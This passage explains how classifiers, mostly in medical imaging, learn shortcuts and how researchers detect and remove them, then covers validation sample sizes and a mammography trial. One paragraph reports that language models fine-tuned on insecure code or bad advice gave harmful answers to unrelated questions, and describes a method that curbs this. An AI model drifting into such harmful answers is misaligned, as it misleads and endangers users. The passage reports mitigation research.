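*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for sound recordings that comes closer to discovering unknown shortcuts. The method first silences or adds noise to short segments of a recording to see how the classifier's output changes. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, then describe the most influential tenth of the recording. A language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class but not in other classes. A description counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

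To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with another sound. They then compared each classifier's accuracy on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The accuracy figures give equal weight to recordings of the target and recordings of anything else.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Related description found |
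|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

Accuracy fell significantly for the first four classifiers, so each had apparently learned its shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts. For the bird classifier, it returned only "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to trace to the wind by listening to the recordings. It found nothing about clocks in the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut.

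The method doesn't need a list of possible shortcuts, but somebody still has to decide which of the descriptions it returns are suspicious. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, it returned "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. The crowd noise was real and could have been another shortcut. The explosion was probably applause that the audio-language models had misidentified, and the beeps may have been fragments of music that the method had cut off abruptly. An auditor who didn't know how the researchers had built the dataset would have to investigate all three. Five pairs of sounds are also too few to estimate how often the method would miss a shortcut elsewhere.

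### What a clean result leaves open

Each method misses different shortcuts, so its usefulness depends on which confounder is present. The following table applies the methods to three confounders from medical imaging. Apart from the glaucoma result for masking, the entries are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Chest drain | Scanner noise throughout the image | Size of the optic disc |
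|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Only if somebody recorded drains | Likely to find it if somebody recorded the scanner | Only if somebody measured the disc |
| Hiding the relevant region | May find it, because part of the tube can lie outside the lungs | May find it, because the noise remains elsewhere | Misses it |
| Attribution maps and clustering | May find it, because a tube is visible | Likely to miss it | Misses it, because the highlighted region is correct |
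| Shortcut testing | Only if somebody recorded drains | Only if somebody recorded the scanner | Only if somebody measured the disc |
| Counterfactual images | Likely to find it if somebody thinks of erasing the tube | Difficult, because the edit must change the whole image | May find it if somebody thinks of resizing the disc |
| Search for failing groups | Only with enough untreated patients in the test set | Only with enough exceptions in the test set | Only with enough exceptions in the test set |

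Running all of these checks would improve the chances of finding a shortcut, but most of them require somebody to suspect the confounder first. A data audit or shortcut test can't examine an attribute that is missing from the records, and people can't test a feature by editing it if they haven't noticed it. Clustered maps, groups on which the model fails and automatic descriptions can reveal a confounder nobody suspected, but only if it leaves a visible pattern or causes errors in the available data, and a person recognises it.

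A test that finds no shortcut rules out only the confounders it tested, and only effects large enough for it to detect. For example, developers may find that changing the scanner's noise pattern in 500 images alters no diagnosis, but the model could still rely on something that nobody thought to record and that differs at the next hospital.

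## Removing a shortcut, and what removal achieves

A developer who finds that a model relies on the scanner can reject the model, restrict its use or try to remove the shortcut. Researchers use "removal" for three different results: the confounder no longer correlates with the right answer in the data, the model no longer encodes the confounder, or the model no longer uses it. A method can achieve one of these without the others.

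### Three meanings of removal

The invented hospital with two scanners had 490 images in each large group and 10 in each small one. If developers keep only 10 images from every group, the scanner no longer helps to predict the diagnosis in the remaining 40. But a model already trained on the original 1,000 images keeps its shortcut until somebody retrains it, and a new model can still learn to recognise the scanner.

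Removing the encoding is more demanding, because it requires that nobody can recover the scanner from the model's internal numbers. A model with no trace of the scanner can't use it. But in the hospital's original mix, the diagnosis alone predicts the scanner in 98% of cases, so removing every trace of the scanner would also remove the diagnosis. Developers therefore have to look for traces among patients with the same diagnosis. Finding none doesn't prove the encoding is gone, since another detector might find some.

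The third meaning concerns the model's answers. If x is a patient's image and x′ is the image the other scanner would have produced, a model that doesn't use the scanner gives the same answer for both:

f(x) = f(x′)

The result that matters to patients is a prediction that doesn't change with the scanner. A model can achieve this even if it still encodes which scanner was used, much as the photoacoustic networks trained on balanced data still encoded the device. Hospitals rarely scan the same patient on two scanners, so researchers usually check for this indirectly, by measuring accuracy in the small groups.

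### Changing what training rewards

Standard training minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Rebalancing gives every group the same total influence. Developers can do this without discarding images by multiplying each image's loss by a weight:

weight = number of images / (number of groups × images in this group)

In the hospital example, the weight is 1,000 / (4 × 10) = 25 for an image from a small group and 1,000 / (4 × 490) ≈ 0.51 for one from a large group. The method requires knowing which group each training image belongs to. It can also fail in large networks, which may memorise the few heavily weighted images, as the widest hair-colour networks did.

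Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average with the worst case:

Standard training: minimise the sum of (share of group × loss in group)

Group DRO: minimise the largest loss in any group

Two of the invented X-ray models show the difference when the loss is the error rate. The mixed model has an average error of 1.8% but an error of 40% in the small groups, while the model that uses only the lesion has an error of 10% in every group. Standard training would therefore select the mixed model for its lower average error, and Group DRO would select the lesion model for its lower worst-group error.

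The usual algorithm for group DRO trains on all groups at once and raises the weight of those with large losses. Because models tend to do worse on new cases from small groups, it can also add C / √n to the loss of a group with n images, where the developer sets C. This addition is seven times as large for a group of 10 images as for a group of 490. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation image, and strong limits on memorisation.

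Someone also has to list the right groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any set of groups contains at least one that is risky to leave out. If the list omits that group, either standard training already solves the reduced problem, or some solution to the reduced problem does worse on the missing group than standard training does. The proof doesn't show that every omitted group suffers.

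Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, relies on differences between data sources, called environments. It looks for features Φ for which a single final classifier w is the best choice everywhere:

minimise the sum of loss(w, Φ) over all environments, where w must be the best classifier for Φ in each one

Suppose the scanner predicts the right answer for 98% of cases at one hospital and 70% at another, while the lung shadow does so for 85% at both. The best weight for the scanner is 3.89 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second, so no classifier that uses the scanner is best at both. The best weight for the shadow is 1.73 at both, so the method should keep the shadow and drop the scanner. In practice, developers replace the strict condition that one classifier be best at both hospitals with a penalty. They need to know which hospital each image came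 from, but not which scanner took it. The method fails if the hospitals don't differ in the right way.

### Correcting a trained model

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), leaves most of a trained network unchanged. The network still converts an image x into features, and developers refit only the weights w of the final step:

minimise the average loss of w · features(x) on a balanced set of images

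Only this balanced set needs group labels, and it should consist of images the network hasn't seen. The method is fast, but it assumes that the network has learned the core feature and just gives it too little weight.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how much last-layer retraining depends on this assumption. In one experiment, a network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts. Alavi then retrained it on pictures in which the shortcuts varied at random. Retraining the whole network gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. In another experiment, with bird photographs, the network already had useful features from pretraining on everyday photographs. Retraining only its last layer gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

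Projection removes the confounder inside the network. Researchers look for a direction v in the internal numbers that separates images with the confounder from images without it. They compare only images with the same diagnosis, so that v doesn't also capture the disease. They then replace each image's internal numbers a:

a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

Here v has length 1, and z is the average for images without the confounder. If a = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The second number is now the same for every image, so later layers can't use it. Developers must know the confounder's value for a representative sample of images. The P-ClArC version removes one direction from one layer, so other traces of the confounder can remain. If the core feature partly lies in the same direction, the projection damages that feature.

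A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the internal numbers alone and penalises the model for reacting to the confounder:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (change in output along v)²

This approach targets the model's use of the confounder rather than its encoding of the confounder. The developer sets λ to choose how much accuracy to give up to reduce that use.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) presented another way to edit a model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a longer list with few active entries, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable feature. The researchers zeroed the 1% of entries most strongly correlated with the confounder and left the classifier unchanged. In their skin photographs, a coloured bandage appeared with half of the benign tumours but only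 0.5% of the malignant ones.

| Labelled images per group | Last-layer retraining | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 30.3% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 58.4% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 74.8% |

The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet50, which scored 33.5% without correction. With 25 or 50 labels per group, last-layer retraining lowered accuracy for the patients it was supposed to help. The sparse autoencoder doesn't always do better, though. On bird pictures with AlexNet, an older network, it reached 41.2% with 25 labels per group, while last-layer retraining reached 58.4%.

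In language models, deleting a direction can destroy something the pretrained model needs for the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore keep the direction and only stop fine-tuning from adding to it. They fine-tune once to find the main direction of change, discard the result, and fine-tune again while subtracting the part of each update g that lies along that direction:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

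The matrix uvᵀ represents the direction, and the angle brackets measure how much of the update lies along it. For the model trained on insecure code, the method eliminated the harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the model still performed 98% as well on the coding task as after ordinary fine-tuning. For a model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced such answers about fivefold, and for the one trained on right-leaning financial advice, it more than halved the political drift. The method needs no group labels, but it can't remove a shortcut learned in pretraining because it limits only what fine-tuning adds.

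### Adding images that an expert has checked

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) fills the small groups with artificial images:

1. An image generator alters each image slightly until the model changes its answer.
2. An expert judges whether the right answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the model probably reacted to a confounder, so the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
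4. If it has, the developers discard the altered image.
5. The developers retrain the model on the enlarged dataset and can repeat the process.

In the hospital, the generator might add scanner A's noise pattern to an image of an ill patient from scanner B. If the model changed its answer to "healthy", the expert would still see the pneumonia, and the image would join those of the ten ill patients from scanner A. The method can work even when a small group starts with no images. Developers can track its progress through feedback accuracy, the share of altered images for which the expert agrees that the answer has changed.

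The next table compares what the methods change and what developers have to know.

| Method | What it changes | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | The data, or how much each image counts | The group of every training image |
| Group DRO | The model's use of the confounder | The group of every training and validation image |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The model's use of unstable features | The environment of every training image |
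| Last-layer retraining | The model's use of features it already has | The groups in a small balanced set |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | The encoding, in one direction | The confounder's value in a sample |
| Penalty (RR-ClArC) | The model's use of one direction | The confounder's value in a sample |
| CFKD | The data, and the model's use after retraining | No groups, but the right answer for each altered image |

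### The Berlin comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under conditions meant to resemble those in medicine, with few images and a strong confounder. They built eight datasets from four tasks. The tasks, with their confounders in brackets, were judging the brightness of a small square (the brightness of the background), recognising a smile (the opacity of a watermark), recognising blond hair (gender), and recognising tumour tissue (the colour cast of each hospital's images).

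Each task had two versions, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the groups had 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the invented hospital. In the asymmetric version, the confounder was evenly split in one class but had the same value in 98% of the other, so only one group was small. The researchers used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Each small group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

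The ninth dataset contained 1,507 real, unaltered microscope images of ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature. The network had to classify follicles as resting or growing. The intended cue was the layers of cells, but growing follicles were also usually larger, so the network could use size as a shortcut.

The researchers trained one ResNet-18 network per dataset and applied every method to it. The table gives average group accuracy on test images when the methods received correct group labels.

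| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
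| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tumour, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tumour, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets, RR-ClArC on three, and Group DRO and last-layer retraining on one each. No method removed the problem on every dataset. On the symmetric smile dataset, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%, which is still only about as good as guessing.

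On the asymmetric tumour dataset, CFKD didn't improve average accuracy. It lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, whereas Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined the altered images, which looked plausible to them, and couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A pathologist might have seen more, but a hospital without rare cases to test on wouldn't have noticed the failure.

The design gave CFKD an important advantage. A model trained on balanced data stood in for the human expert, so CFKD benefited from knowledge of rare cases that the other methods didn't have. A real expert would have had to judge four altered images for each original, or 4,000 per constructed dataset, and would have made different mistakes. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

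Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because the researchers reused training images for it, rather than setting new ones aside, so that every method had the same data. The networks had usually memorised all 32 images in the balanced set, which left almost no error to correct. The method came second on the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still made mistakes on them.

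Having only two validation images per small group caused problems for every method that used them. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Methods with many possible settings were affected most, because at least one setting was likely to get both images right by luck. When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to the asymmetric hair dataset, a projection at layer 1 did best on the validation images, but a projection at layer 6 did best on the test images.

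The researchers then repeated the comparison without giving the methods correct group labels. They tried to obtain labels by clustering attribution maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis, but the results were unusable for four of the nine datasets: both hair datasets, one smile dataset and one tumour dataset. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so a person had to mark most of the usable clusters on a plot. In some tumour images, the analysis picked out a different confounder from the one the researchers were trying to label, a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

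Correcting a network with poor group labels could make it less accurate. When RR-ClArC used labels from the clustering, its average group accuracy on the follicles was 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD avoids this problem because it uses no group labels. Its overall success is good evidence that adding the missing kinds of cases helps when data are scarce. But the comparison covered one type of network, two-class image tasks and one intended confounder at a time, so it can't establish which method would work best in a hospital.

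### Suppressing one shortcut while another remains

In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another, and compared this to Whac-A-Mole. Their pictures show cars with two potential shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Alavi trained a network on these pictures with a method that gives extra weight to the examples an earlier model got wrong. The accuracy gap caused by the background closed, but the gap caused by the object widened to 16.4 percentage points.

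Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model, which works like the weighted vote described earlier. Suppose the lung shadow is right in 85% of cases, the scanner in 90% and the patient's posture in 80%, which gives them weights of 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. The table shows the total for the right answer in images where the shadow is correct. The model is right if this total is positive.

| Which confounders mislead | Nothing removed | Posture removed | Scanner removed | Both removed |
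|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Scanner | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Posture | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

Removing only posture harms patients whose scanner is misleading, because posture had been compensating for the scanner, whose weight hasn't changed. The worst total still improves, from −1.85 to −0.46, and Alavi proves that removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

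Removing only the scanner makes every total positive. In general, the model is right in all four situations if the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Developers therefore do not always need to remove every shortcut, and they gain most by starting with the strongest.

Alavi found the same pattern in a network that classified bird photographs with confounding backgrounds and watermarks. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only a misleading background. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with neither shortcut removed to 85.8% with the watermark removed, 93.4% with the background removed, and 98.2% with both removed. A developer who checked only one of these groups could mistake an improvement for a failure, or the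 reverse.

Unknown shortcuts are harder to deal with. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi removed four. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 percentage points in the groups where only the other four were misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that evaluations usually confirm only that a corrected model avoids the known shortcut, not that it has learned the core feature. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for several shortcuts, describes its aim as "mitigating the influence of shortcut learning, not eliminating" it. It also reports that a strong and a weak shortcut together could lead to results between those for each alone, and leaves the reason open.

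Methods that edit images can also accidentally change the core feature. In the example above, suppose developers have removed the scanner confounder but not posture. If a share δ of the edited images shows the wrong kind of lung for its label, the shadow appears to be right in only 0.85 × (1 − δ) + 0.15 × δ of the training cases. At a δ of about 7%, this falls to 80%, and posture becomes as influential as the shadow. If developers have removed both confounders, the shadow remains the stronger influence until δ reaches 50%.

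Real networks can be just as sensitive to faulty edits. With 5% faulty edits, the bird network corrected for background alone had a worst-group accuracy of 63.4%, lower than with no correction. In these experiments, Alavi composed the pictures from separate parts, so the correct edits were exact. When an image generator made the edits on a standard set of bird pictures, worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, compared with about 94% for exact edits. The generator rarely damaged the birds, but often failed to change the type of background. CFKD therefore needs both a reliable generator and a reliable expert.

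### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

A correction can also work where the training data came from and fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to recognise one of three conditions or the absence of any finding. To find out whether the models used age, sex or race as shortcuts, they measured how well a simple classifier could recover these attributes from each model's features, and how much more often the model missed disease in one demographic group than in another.

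Standard models missed enlarged hearts about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. Models that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 for the combinations the researchers highlight. This pattern suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since a disease may be harder to see in some patients.

Yang and colleagues tested Group DRO, rebalancing and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network tries to recover the attribute from the model's features, and the model learns to prevent this:

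model's loss = disease loss − λ × the second network's loss

Several methods nearly closed the gaps on held-out images from Boston without much loss in AUC. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston had a higher AUC elsewhere, but smaller gaps in Boston didn't reliably mean smaller gaps elsewhere. When models detected fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere was 0.98. When they detected collapsed lungs, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that seemed fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, and weakly positive in another 3.

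A separate model trained on X-rays from California shows how this can happen. In California, it wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy about equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, a difference nobody could have seen in the Californian results.

The study also offers some support for removing the encoding. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, models that encoded the least about the attribute had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training, which directly targets the encoding, did best among the methods. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, exaggerate the certainty because they come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages. The finding still makes sense, because a model that barely encodes an attribute should be less affected when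 the attribute's relationship to disease changes.

Newer and larger models haven't solved the problem by themselves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares a leading chest X-ray model with radiologists on five international datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these disparities were larger than the radiologists'. Its features also revealed more about patients' demographics than radiologists could tell from the images. The study didn't test whether removing this information would reduce the disparities.

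### When standard training does as well

In several large benchmarks, standard training has sometimes matched or beaten methods designed to remove shortcuts, as Delzer and Bender note. One reason is that developers often test a new method on datasets with plenty of labelled rare cases, which makes its settings easier to choose. Another is that these methods can't help much when a model trained the standard way relies little on shortcuts.

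Gourabathina and colleagues recently compared their method, MARLA, with many others on seven datasets. One was GRACE, an international registry of patients treated in hospital for heart attacks and related conditions. On GRACE, standard training was 93.3% accurate in the worst group and 95.1% accurate on average, so no group was far behind. When the researchers chose settings without using group labels, 13 of the 15 other methods did worse than standard training in the worst group. One of them, which retrains on a first model's mistakes, scored 67.2%. MARLA scored 94.2%, but its results varied by more than its 0.9-point advantage over standard training.

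On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, by contrast, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% under standard training to 75.8%. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.1%, so the model became less accurate for most patients. Developers should therefore measure whether a model does much worse on any group before correcting it, because a correction applied as a precaution can create a gap that wasn't there.

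### The cost of discarding information

A confounder can carry real information, so a model that stops using it makes more errors wherever it still predicts the label. In Alavi's cat and dog pictures, standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on a same-distribution test, while a model using only the animals could reach only about 73%. The extra accuracy is real if the shortcuts remain when the model is used, but if they disappear, the test score overstates how well the model will perform.

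In the earlier example, switching from the scanner to the lung shadow corrected 17 errors per 1,000 patients but caused 147 new ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the switch is worthwhile only where the scanner's accuracy could fall below the shadow's 85%. The switch can be worthwhile immediately if the corrected errors are on average at least about nine times as harmful as the new ones, for instance because the corrected errors concern ill outpatients.

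Removing a demographic shortcut can also make a model's stated probabilities less accurate for some groups. Yang and colleagues found that models with more equal error rates across groups tended to have less equal calibration when they judged whether an X-ray was normal. For age, the correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85. If a disease is more common in older people, a model generally can't have both equal error rates and equally accurate probabilities across age groups. A stated risk of 20% might then mean an actual risk of 15% for a young patient and 25% for an old one, which matters if doctors use the number to decide on treatment.

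Some demographic features are also causes of disease. Yang and colleagues cite sex and breast cancer as an example and argue that a model's reliance on such a feature should match the feature's true effect instead of falling to zero. Few datasets show how large that effect is. Race can be related to disease through income or access to care, and this relationship differs between places and changes over time.

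Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut from the image model and still use the information it carried. If the hip fracture model judged only the bone, for example, a doctor could combine its score with the patient's age and recent fall without counting them twice. When the system moved to another hospital, staff could adjust the weight of each factor separately. But this works only if somebody has recorded the information and the correction has stopped the image model from using it.

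## How much evidence would justify use

A corrected model may still rely on a shortcut that nobody has found, so a hospital needs direct evidence that the model works for the patients it is most likely to fail. Those patients are usually rare, so this evidence is hard to collect.

### How many patients

Suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of at most 1% in one group of patients. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be:

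0.99ⁿ

If a model is wrong on 1% of cases in a group, the chance that it makes no errors in a test first falls below 5% at 299 cases. A developer who tests 299 cases from the group without an error can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. In the invented hospital with two scanners, ill patients from scanner A make up 1% of all patients, so finding 299 of them would take about 29,900 consecutive patients.

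| Highest acceptable error rate in the group | Cases needed, with no errors | Consecutive patients, if the group is 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

Even a good model will often fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A developer can allow for one error by testing 473 cases, or for two by testing 628. The developer has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad model by chance.

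The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of the group's future patients, that somebody knows the right answer for each, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Shortcuts tend to violate the last assumption, because patients who share a scanner also share its errors. Statisticians usually correct for this by reducing the sample size:

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

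Here m is the number of cases per hospital and r is the correlation between errors at the same hospital. If the 299 cases come from three hospitals, about 100 from each, and r is 0.05, they provide only about as much evidence as 50 independent cases. Fifty cases without an error rule out only error rates above roughly 6%.

The right answers are also hard to establish. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient's disease, the hospital's records list that patient as healthy. Finding such patients requires following everyone who got an all-clear, sometimes for years.

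### How many hospitals

More patients from the same hospital can't show that a model works elsewhere. For that purpose, each hospital counts as a single case. If a developer tests n randomly chosen hospitals and the model fails at none, the largest share of all hospitals at which it could still fail, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Hospitals tested, with no failures | Share of hospitals that could still fail |
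|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Yang and colleagues tested their chest X-ray models on five collections from outside Boston. Even if those five had been chosen at random and the models had performed perfectly on all of them, the models could still have failed on data from 45% of other sources.

Test hospitals are rarely a random sample. Developers test where they have partners, often hospitals with research staff and well-organised digital archives. If the partners all use the same equipment, testing ten may reveal little more about a scanner shortcut than testing one. Each hospital also has to supply enough cases to reveal a failure. It would take about 1.76 million patients in total to show, separately at each of 59 hospitals, that the error rate is at most 1% in a group that makes up 1% of patients.

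In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because it leaves out everything else the developer knows. A developer who suspects that the model uses the scanner as a shortcut can choose five hospitals that use scanners in different ways, and may learn more from them than from ten chosen at random.

A developer who plans to supply only ten hospitals can avoid the sampling problem by testing the model at all ten.

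### External and local validation

Most models do worse at new hospitals. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep-learning models in which almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop in performance of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) gives typical drops in AUC of 0.05 to 0.15 for radiology and 0.04 to 0.10 for intensive care.

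When a model's AUC drops at another hospital, shortcuts are only one possible reason. Vallée also mentions differences in the mix of patients and in how hospitals label their cases. A model that relies only on the lungs will have a lower AUC at a hospital with mostly mild cases, because mild disease is harder to see. Developers who treat every drop as a sign of a shortcut may therefore try to correct a model that was using the right evidence.

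In 2023, Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and periodically afterward. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for such testing, because good results on one outside dataset don't guarantee good results on another. Repeating the tests matters as much as running them locally. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* cites Van Calster and colleagues' description of validation as a "snapshot", and *From bedside to bench* adds that no tool is ever "fully validated", because patients and care keep changing.

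A local test gives a hospital the most relevant evidence about its own patients, but not much of it. A hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year would need three years to collect 299 patients from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and it might have a new version of the software by then.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass local validation repeatedly. At the hospital where the scanner predicts the diagnosis in 98% of cases, the rule that uses only the scanner would get an excellent overall score every year until somebody moved a scanner. Testing at another hospital, where the scanners are arranged differently, could reveal the fault before then. External validation is therefore worth keeping alongside local validation, even if a hospital is concerned only with its own patients.

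### Silent running

In silent running, a model receives live cases and staff record its answers without showing them to anyone treating the patients. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as a step between tests on stored records and clinical use. Silent running lets a hospital check the model's accuracy, the quality of the incoming data and whether the system fits into daily work, without putting patients at risk.

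Silent running is particularly good at exposing a model's reliance on clues that exist in stored records but not at the moment of decision, such as surgical ink around skin lesions. Staff can also compare when the model gives its answers with when patients are treated. This would show, for example, whether a model for detecting collapsed lungs recognises most of them only on X-rays taken after a doctor has inserted a drain.

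Running a model silently doesn't show what would change if people relied on it, because its output can't affect what they do. For example, doctors who rely on a warning system may order fewer tests when they are worried about a patient. A system that used the timing of those tests to make predictions would then lose some of that information, even if it had scored well throughout the silent period.

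The problem is worse in driving. When software plans in the background while a person drives, the car's recent motion still reflects the person's decisions, so this kind of trial misses the same failures as a test on recorded drives.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

A randomised trial shows what happens when people act on a model's answers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

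*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results, in which the rates were 6.4 and 5.0 and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting them also partly solves the problem of not knowing the right answers, since it reveals cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

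| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set 20% as the largest acceptable increase in this rate, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not raise the rate much, but it doesn't establish that AI lowered it. Screening with AI did find a significantly larger share of the cancers (p = 0.031). The improvement was consistent across ages and breast densities, which makes a large failure in one of those groups less likely.

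The trial provides little evidence about rarer groups. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. A group that made up 1% of the participants would have had about one interval cancer in each half of the trial. If the software had doubled the rate in that group, the researchers would have seen about two cancers instead of one, which could easily happen by chance.

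The trial also doesn't show what evidence the software uses. A mark that particular Swedish machines leave on their images could have helped it throughout, and the results would include that help. Some non-randomised studies also reported higher detection rates with AI, including increases of 17% and 18%, so the benefit probably isn't unique to this programme. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results don't apply to a programme in which software clears women on its own.

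Software also changes faster than trials finish. The women in MASAI joined in 2021 and 2022, when the trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader, and the trial didn't test that change.

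### Monitoring after release

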